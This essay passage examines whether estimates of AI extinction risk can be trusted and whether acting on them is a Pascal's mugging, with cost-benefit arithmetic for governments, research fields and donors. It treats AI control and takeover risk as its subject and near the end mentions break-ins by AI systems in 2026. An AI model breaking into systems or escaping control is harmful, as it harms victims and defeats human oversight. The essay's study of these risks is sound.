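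A theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can use the relation between size and frequency to work out how often a huge one should occur. The future of AI depends on inventions and political decisions, for which there is no comparable theory. Some researchers estimate how much computation human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain. Even if they are right, we still wouldn't know whether people could control such an AI.

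That leaves the forecaster's own judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons participants in the 2022 tournament gave and found much the same speculation as in everyday conversations about superintelligence. Gold (2026) makes a similar complaint about Hubinger's 10% in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*. Most people will take the 10% for an expert estimate because of Hubinger's job, although no field has a record of predicting extinction by AI.

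They also argue that we cannot find out who is good at predicting rare disasters. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who knows it too but never gives a probability below 1%. The second exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. But if the events cover the whole range of probabilities evenly, it would take around a trillion forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster is better using the Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy.

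This last argument proves less than it seems to. Detecting the mistake takes so many forecasts only because rare events are scored together with ordinary ones. It takes far fewer if the rare events are scored separately. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 1,000 independent one-in-a-million events expects about ten of them to happen, and almost certainly none will. The main difficulty is finding 1,000 rare events similar enough to an AI catastrophe that skill at forecasting them would carry over to forecasting it. This is the reference-class problem again, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about that problem is sound.

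Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who join the field already believe that AI will change the world, and in some circles a high estimate shows commitment. Scoring rules may also contribute, since one common rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor say that an unsure forecaster should therefore report the high end of her range. But if she thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million, she gets the best expected score under that rule by reporting the average, about 0.5%. This is much closer to the higher figure, but it isn't an exaggeration, because it is the right number for calculating expected value.

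The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that governments still have to decide what to do. Leaving AI companies alone is also a policy, and anyone who defends it because they think the danger is tiny relies on an estimate with no better basis than Irving's. Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this by pointing out that governments don't prepare for alien invasions either, although nobody can calculate that risk. But nobody is trying to bring about an alien invasion, whereas several companies are trying to build superhuman AI, and some of their own researchers say they don't know how to control it. A non-expert can take these facts seriously without believing any particular percentage.

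Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest against policies that would heavily burden people who don't share the fear behind them. They think a liberal state shouldn't restrict freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and give the example of stopping companies from releasing AI models for anyone to use. This is a good reason to require more than a forecast before banning something. It is a weaker objection to measures that impose little burden, such as outside testing, and no objection to using forecasts to decide where to donate or what work to do, which they explicitly allow. Narayanan is also one of the researchers behind the 2026 panel, whose questions are mostly about things that people can check within a few years, such as how much electricity AI will use.

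On the tournament's resolved questions, the median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual forecast, so combining forecasts can help even when forecasters share some biases. But it couldn't correct errors that most forecasters shared, such as expecting too little progress in AI and too much in green technology. Shared errors can therefore make a whole group too relaxed as well as too alarmed.

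### Beyond the first objection

If a non-expert cannot settle the matter by counting, scoring or questioning motives, they can still examine some of the arguments. Gowers describes how he began to do this. He had always worried more about climate change, but he knew that many very intelligent people disagreed and that he had thought much less about AI.

Part of Gowers had avoided the subject. He wondered whether, if he came to believe in a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone within five years, he could look his young grandson in the face without making a big effort to prevent it. He compares this to his refusal to read the philosopher Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* after hearing that nobody could read it and stay a meat-eater. His reluctance is the reverse of Trammell's effect. Some people never hear the arguments because they fear being convinced, so their lack of concern is hardly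 evidence against the danger.

In January 2025 Gowers recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, which never appeared. Gowers thinks this was probably mainly because he had offered little beyond the objections that occur to everyone first. His main objection was that an AI would have to want things before it could want to kill us. A standard reply is that a system can pursue a goal without having feelings about it, as a chess program defends its king without longing to win. Someone who accepts this reply can then ask whether future systems will pursue goals persistently enough, and across enough different situations, to become dangerous. That question is harder, and the behaviour of real AI agents provides some evidence on it.

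After joining the institute's panel in 2026, he read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, within 24 hours. He found it better than the reviews had led him to expect. He still says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular view. He hopes only that people who dismiss the danger for the usual first reasons will notice that those reasons have answers, which they now need to address.

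Most people could copy this method. You write down your objection, look for the best reply, and then check what informed critics say about that reply. This takes some patience but no ability to build an AI system, and it uses the kind of evidence Goldman recommends when he tells non-experts to notice whose points go unanswered.

It also has a weakness, which Gowers's reading illustrates. The founder of a safety institute asked him to join its panel, a mathematician who had moved into AI safety gave him the book, and the book's authors are among the most worried people in the field. He was hearing the second round of the argument from people who had found every round persuasive. Someone who follows his example should also read sceptics who know the standard replies. Otherwise, that reader is like the young Scott Alexander, who found each book about ancient history convincing until he read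 the next.

Learning that an objection has a good answer also justifies a smaller change of mind than it may seem to. Suppose a non-expert puts the risk at 0.1% because she is sure of her objection, and would otherwise accept the 5% median from the 2023 survey. If she reads both sides and decides there is an even chance that the objection is sound, her estimate should rise to about 2.5%. Even if the objection failed completely, she would need separate reasons to think that Irving's 50% is right and most of the surveyed researchers are wrong.

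## Does the case for acting on AI risk depend on tiny probabilities?

A non-expert who estimates the risk from AI at 2.5% still has to decide whether to act. Some critics think that anyone who acts on such warnings has fallen for a Pascal's mugging. In *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*, Cohen imagines a planet whose people give vast resources to anyone claiming to be an alien in need. Con artists would soon take nearly everything the planet produced, so Cohen would first ask each claimant for evidence. He then turns to people who predict that AI will inevitably cause armageddon.

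The usual answer is that experts' probabilities are far from tiny. An early form of this answer appears in Yudkowsky's *The Pascal's wager fallacy fallacy* (2009), which is mostly about cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Someone says that cryonics could add a thousand years to your life, and someone else replies, "Isn't that a form of Pascal's Wager?" Yudkowsky thinks the second speaker has noticed a large payoff and assumed that the probability is minute. The wager's faults are its minute probability and the possibility of rival gods, not its large payoff.

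Later writers on AI also answer that the probability is not tiny. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, dislikes calling the risk "nonzero" because people hear "very small." He puts it at roughly 10% over the next hundred years and says he is not making a Pascal's wager argument. *Big Bang, Low Bar* dismisses the mugging objection as irrelevant to AI because the claimed probabilities are so high.

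But a high estimate doesn't rule out a Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky later repeated his point in a forum comment titled *PASCAL’S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS*. One commenter replied that a mugging with a finite payoff works only if the victim's probability is high enough, so the victim's mistake may be to set it too high. The commenter gave 1 in 2,000 as an example of a "silly high" prior.

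### God's coin

Thornley (2026) argues in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* that both sides are looking at the wrong number. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) In his story, everyone knows that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make the coin land heads if you give him your wallet. You think the chance that he can do it is minute, but he points out that the number of people whose fate depends on the coin is large enough to outweigh the small chance.

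You object that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging. The stranger says that it can't be, because the chance of hell is 50%.

His reply shouldn't persuade you. The 50% is only the baseline risk, and your choice should depend on the probability that you would make a difference, which is still minute. The same reasoning would apply if an asteroid had a 50% chance of hitting the Earth.

If an action can only help, the probability that it makes the difference is the baseline risk multiplied by the fraction of that risk it removes. Someone who accepts Irving's 50% but can remove only a trillionth of the risk has a 1 in 2 trillion chance of making the difference. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and can remove a hundredth of it has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The baseline risk sets an upper limit on this chance but doesn't determine how close anyone can get to it.

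Thornley doesn't conclude that work on AI safety is a mugging, because he thinks your own chance of averting a catastrophe is high enough to take seriously. He thinks this partly because at most about four links of acquaintance separate you from presidents and the heads of AI companies. This is the weaker half of his argument. If you had a 1 in 100 chance of persuading the next person at each of four links, your message would reach the president once in 100 million attempts, and the president would still have to do something that worked.

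Some people answer the charge by saying that the risk is high, and a reader of Thornley's post defended them. They are usually discussing what a government should do, and they assume that a government could greatly reduce a large risk if it tried. This assumption is much safer for a government than for one donor, since governments can pass laws and sign treaties. It could still be false, because a risk may be high because nobody knows how to reduce it.

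### From a government to one donor

The size of the difference therefore depends on who is acting. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley make the case for US government action without giving any weight to future generations. They propose measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They think these measures would cut the probability of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

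Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so the measures would reduce each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation. At $7 million per life saved, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, the total benefit is $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the whole benefit arrives after ten years and discount it at 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost.

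The 0.1-point figure is a judgment and covers all three dangers. Work on AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the cost and, on the same assumptions, would pay for itself if it reduced the probability of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about AI alone. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country produces per person in a year. Jones assumes that AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction, that money could remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, again with no weight on future generations.

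Nobody has tested these assumptions about effectiveness, but Jones also shows when the argument fails. If the baseline risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending is five times less effective, the best amount to spend is zero. It was also zero in a third of his 10 million simulations, which varied the assumptions at random. A mugger could offset a lower probability by promising more, but Jones can't, because he counts only people who are already alive.

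*The Economics of p(doom)* finds that society should give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid existential risk, even on LeCun's very low estimate of that risk. But it compares a world with risky AI to one where the payment guarantees a good outcome. This assumes that spending could remove the whole baseline risk, an assumption Thornley warns against.

Gowers estimates that mathematicians as a field could save over eight million expected lives by cutting AI risk by 0.1%. This holds only if he means 0.1 percentage points. With about 8.2 billion people alive, cutting a 5% risk to 4.9% saves 8.2 million expected lives. Cutting it by 0.1% of itself, to 4.995%, saves 410,000. If the risk starts at 0.1%, the same proportional cut saves only 8,200.

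Even in percentage points, how ambitious the figure is depends on the baseline risk. Mathematicians would need to remove 1/500 of the danger if you accept Irving's 50%, but more than a quarter of it if you accept the superforecasters' 0.38%.

The table compares a government, a research field and one donor, using eight billion people alive now and 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) possible future people. The inputs are illustrative. The first row uses Shulman and Thornley's cost and their 0.1-point reduction in risk, but for a catastrophe that would kill everyone. In the second row, the field achieves a tenth of what Gowers supposes, and in the third, the donor achieves a share of that in proportion to her money.

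| Who acts | Cost | Chance of making the difference | Expected lives saved, people alive now | Expected lives saved, with future people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A government | $400 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 10 trillion |
| A research field | $10 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 1 trillion |
| One donor | $1,000 | 1 in 100 billion | 0.08 | 100,000 |

If we count only people alive now, the donor and the field both pay $12,500 for each expected life saved. The donor's chance of making the difference is ten million times smaller, but so is her contribution. Whether $12,500 is a good price depends on what else the money could do. It is far less than the millions of dollars per life that a government pays for safer roads. But if a health charity can save a life for $5,000, her $1,000 would save 0.2 lives there, and she should prefer the charity. If the field achieved the full 0.1 points,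 her $1,000 would save 0.8 expected lives, and she should prefer the research. People who disagree about which to fund may simply disagree about how well the research works, as they might with any other project.

Once future people are counted, the donor should choose the research even if it is 100,000 times less effective than the table assumes, because it would still save one expected life against the charity's 0.2. (Saving lives through the charity may also affect the future, which would narrow the gap.) Tarsney quotes a more extreme argument from Bostrom, who gives a 1% chance to an estimate that the future could contain 10⁵² lives. Cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is then worth 10³⁰ lives. That reduction is a difference-making probability of 1 in 10²⁰, far smaller than any in the table.

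You can often tell whether an argument depends on such stakes by making its probability much smaller and seeing whether the advice changes. Jones's advice changes when the risk falls by a factor of ten. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* finds that research into the risk it discusses would be justified even at a thousandth of the author's probability, provided that Pascal's mugging doesn't turn out to require a very large reduction in the stakes.

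Shulman and Thornley think the argument from future people would demand too much of governments. If the loss of future generations outweighs everything else, a government should accept extreme costs for minuscule reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies, or pay researchers large salaries to stay away from technologies that are only slightly dangerous. Voters would reject this. They would have less reason to reject the $400 billion of measures, since Americans alive today would receive benefits worth some $517 billion, about 80% of the total benefit to Americans.

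### Pilots and voters

Even if the donor's gift is good value, its chance of making the difference is only 1 in 100 billion, and she may feel that by acting on it she is doing what Pascal did. One effective altruist replies with a comparison from safety engineering. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and engine failures cause fatal crashes on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still practise for engine failure in simulators and plan for it before every take-off. Nobody regards this as a case of Pascal's mugging, even though most pilots will never need the training.

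The same is true of voting, since your chance of deciding even a close election is at most about ten divided by the number of voters. If people should ignore chances below one in a million, almost nobody should vote to change the result of an election with more than 10 million voters.

The comparison works well for the first two rows of the table, where the chances are far above one in a million. The comparison's author uses one in a million as a deliberately cautious boundary and accepts that 1 in 10 billion, which is ten times the donor's chance, looks Pascalian.

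She can answer that her gift is one of many. Ten million people giving $1,000 each would fund the whole field, and together they would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing extinction. If each of them dismissed her own share of that chance, they would lose all of it. This is a good reply when contributions add up, as votes do. It doesn't help the stranger who claims to control God's coin, because if he is lying, giving him ten million wallets would achieve no more than giving him one. Research is somewhere between these cases, because some contributions build on each other, but all of them may fail if the whole field has misunderstood the problem.

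The time required also matters, since voting takes an hour and working on AI safety can take a whole career. In one online discussion, a participant estimated an individual's effect on the risk at about 50 in a million, or 1 in 20,000, and still thought that spending a career on that chance was Pascalian. Others disagreed, since few people would call a generous lottery a mugging because only one ticket in 20,000 wins. By the standards of safety engineering, 1 in 20,000 is a large probability. Someone may reasonably prefer not to risk her career on those odds, but that preference isn't evidence that anyone has tricked her.

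More seriously, an action can also make things worse. People who work on AI safety disagree about which of their colleagues' projects increase the danger, for example by helping companies build more capable systems. Suppose a donation has a 1.2 in 100 billion chance of preventing extinction and a 1 in 100 billion chance of causing it. The net reduction in risk is 0.2 in 100 billion, a sixth of the first figure, and a small error in either estimate could mean the donation does more harm than good. Counting vast future populations multiplies the possible harm as well as the possible good.

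### The price of a pint

Dylan Balfour shows in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* how far this kind of reasoning can go. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is preparing a plague that will end humanity. The stranger says the brewery that makes the descendant's beer is developing the only vaccine that will be ready in time, but needs another £2 to pay its electricity bill, so buying the stranger a pint would save the world.

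Pascal gives the plague a probability of one in a billion. If the plague is real, he puts the chance that his £2 will make the difference at one in a million. The combined probability is one in a quadrillion. But the Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years, or about 10 quadrillion people in all, so buying the pint saves ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that there is a 99% chance humanity will die out early from some other cause, but the pint still saves a tenth of a life in expectation, so he buys it.

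The stranger's argument is very weak without the figure for the future population, which comes from published research. A one-in-a-quadrillion chance of saving eight billion people is worth eight millionths of a life in expectation. If a health charity can save a life for $5,000, giving it the £2 instead would do nearly 70 times as much good.

Once Pascal counts future people, he can still refuse by finding a better long shot. On the table's figures, giving £2 to AI research is more than 20 times as likely to save humanity as the pint is. But this only replaces one long shot with another, and the stranger warns in parting that tiny chances of affecting humanity's future will now dictate Pascal's choices for the rest of his life. Suppose he has to choose between two grocery shops. Driving to one takes him past an important diplomatic building, where he might crash into an envoy who is about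 to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies that the same shop has calming blue packaging, which might keep some future leader from making a rash decision. He suggests that the two possibilities cancel, but the stranger answers, as before, that they almost certainly don't match exactly.

This is a good objection to anyone who says the future is so large that even the smallest chance justifies a donation. It doesn't affect the arguments of Jones or of Shulman and Thornley, which leave out future people. A donor who does count them needs a reason to trust her estimate of 1 in 100 billion more than Pascal trusts his story about the blue packaging.

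### When "Pascalian" means that nobody can check

Many critics who call the case for acting on AI risk Pascalian mean that people want to change laws or careers because of probabilities that nobody can check, so this arithmetic would not address their objection. In this sense, a 10% estimate can be Pascalian, while a one in a trillion chance that astronomers derive from long observation of asteroids might not be. Cohen seems to be making this objection, since people who think doom is inevitable aren't relying on a small probability.

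Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, makes the complaint more precise. He defines a risk as the probability of a hazard, multiplied by the value of what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that is. In warnings of extinction, the exposure is enormous and could include every human life until the Sun burns out, but the hazard is just "AI," a term Benthall considers far too vague for such a serious claim.

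Citing high expert estimates doesn't answer these critics, because those estimates are what they distrust. Thornley's correction strengthens their complaint, because the difference-making probability depends on how much an action would reduce the risk as well as how large the risk is, and the reduction is even harder to check. The comparison with pilots fails here too, since airlines have records of millions of flights.

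*Big Bang, Low Bar* offers a better reply, based on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The engineer Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues had warned against the launch, also without large statistical trials to cite. The paper argues that AI differs from such cases only in degree. When doing nothing is itself a choice, people have to use whatever rough estimates they have. The *Challenger* case shows that a warning can deserve attention even without a reliable probability. But the difference in degree is large, because the engineers were worried about a particular seal and had seen such seals damaged after earlier flights.

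Another reply is to ask how high the probability would have to be to justify acting. Someone who can't choose between 0.1% and 10% may still be able to judge whether $10 billion of work on AI would cut the risk by more than 1 in 65,000. This test shows how wrong the estimate could be before the advice changed, though the estimate itself still can't be checked. The test works only if the stakes are limited. If future people count in full, the required cut becomes so small that no evidence could show whether the work would achieve it. An argument that needs astronomical stakes is then Pascalian in both senses.

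Shulman and Thornley answer the charge most directly in their discussion of pandemics. Pandemics as bad as Covid-19 have happened about once a century, and one estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% is therefore worth $32 billion a year, more than their proposed measures would cost. This argument doesn't depend on a forecast of human extinction, though the same measures would also make extinction less likely.

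Some measures against AI risk could pass a similar test. The break-ins by AI systems in 2026 had victims, and people can count later break-ins to see whether outside testing or better containment makes them rarer. A government could adopt such measures just to reduce break-ins. It could not defend a long pause in AI development in the same way, because a pause is mainly meant to prevent something that has never happened. Supporters of a pause have to persuade people to act on estimates that those people can't check.
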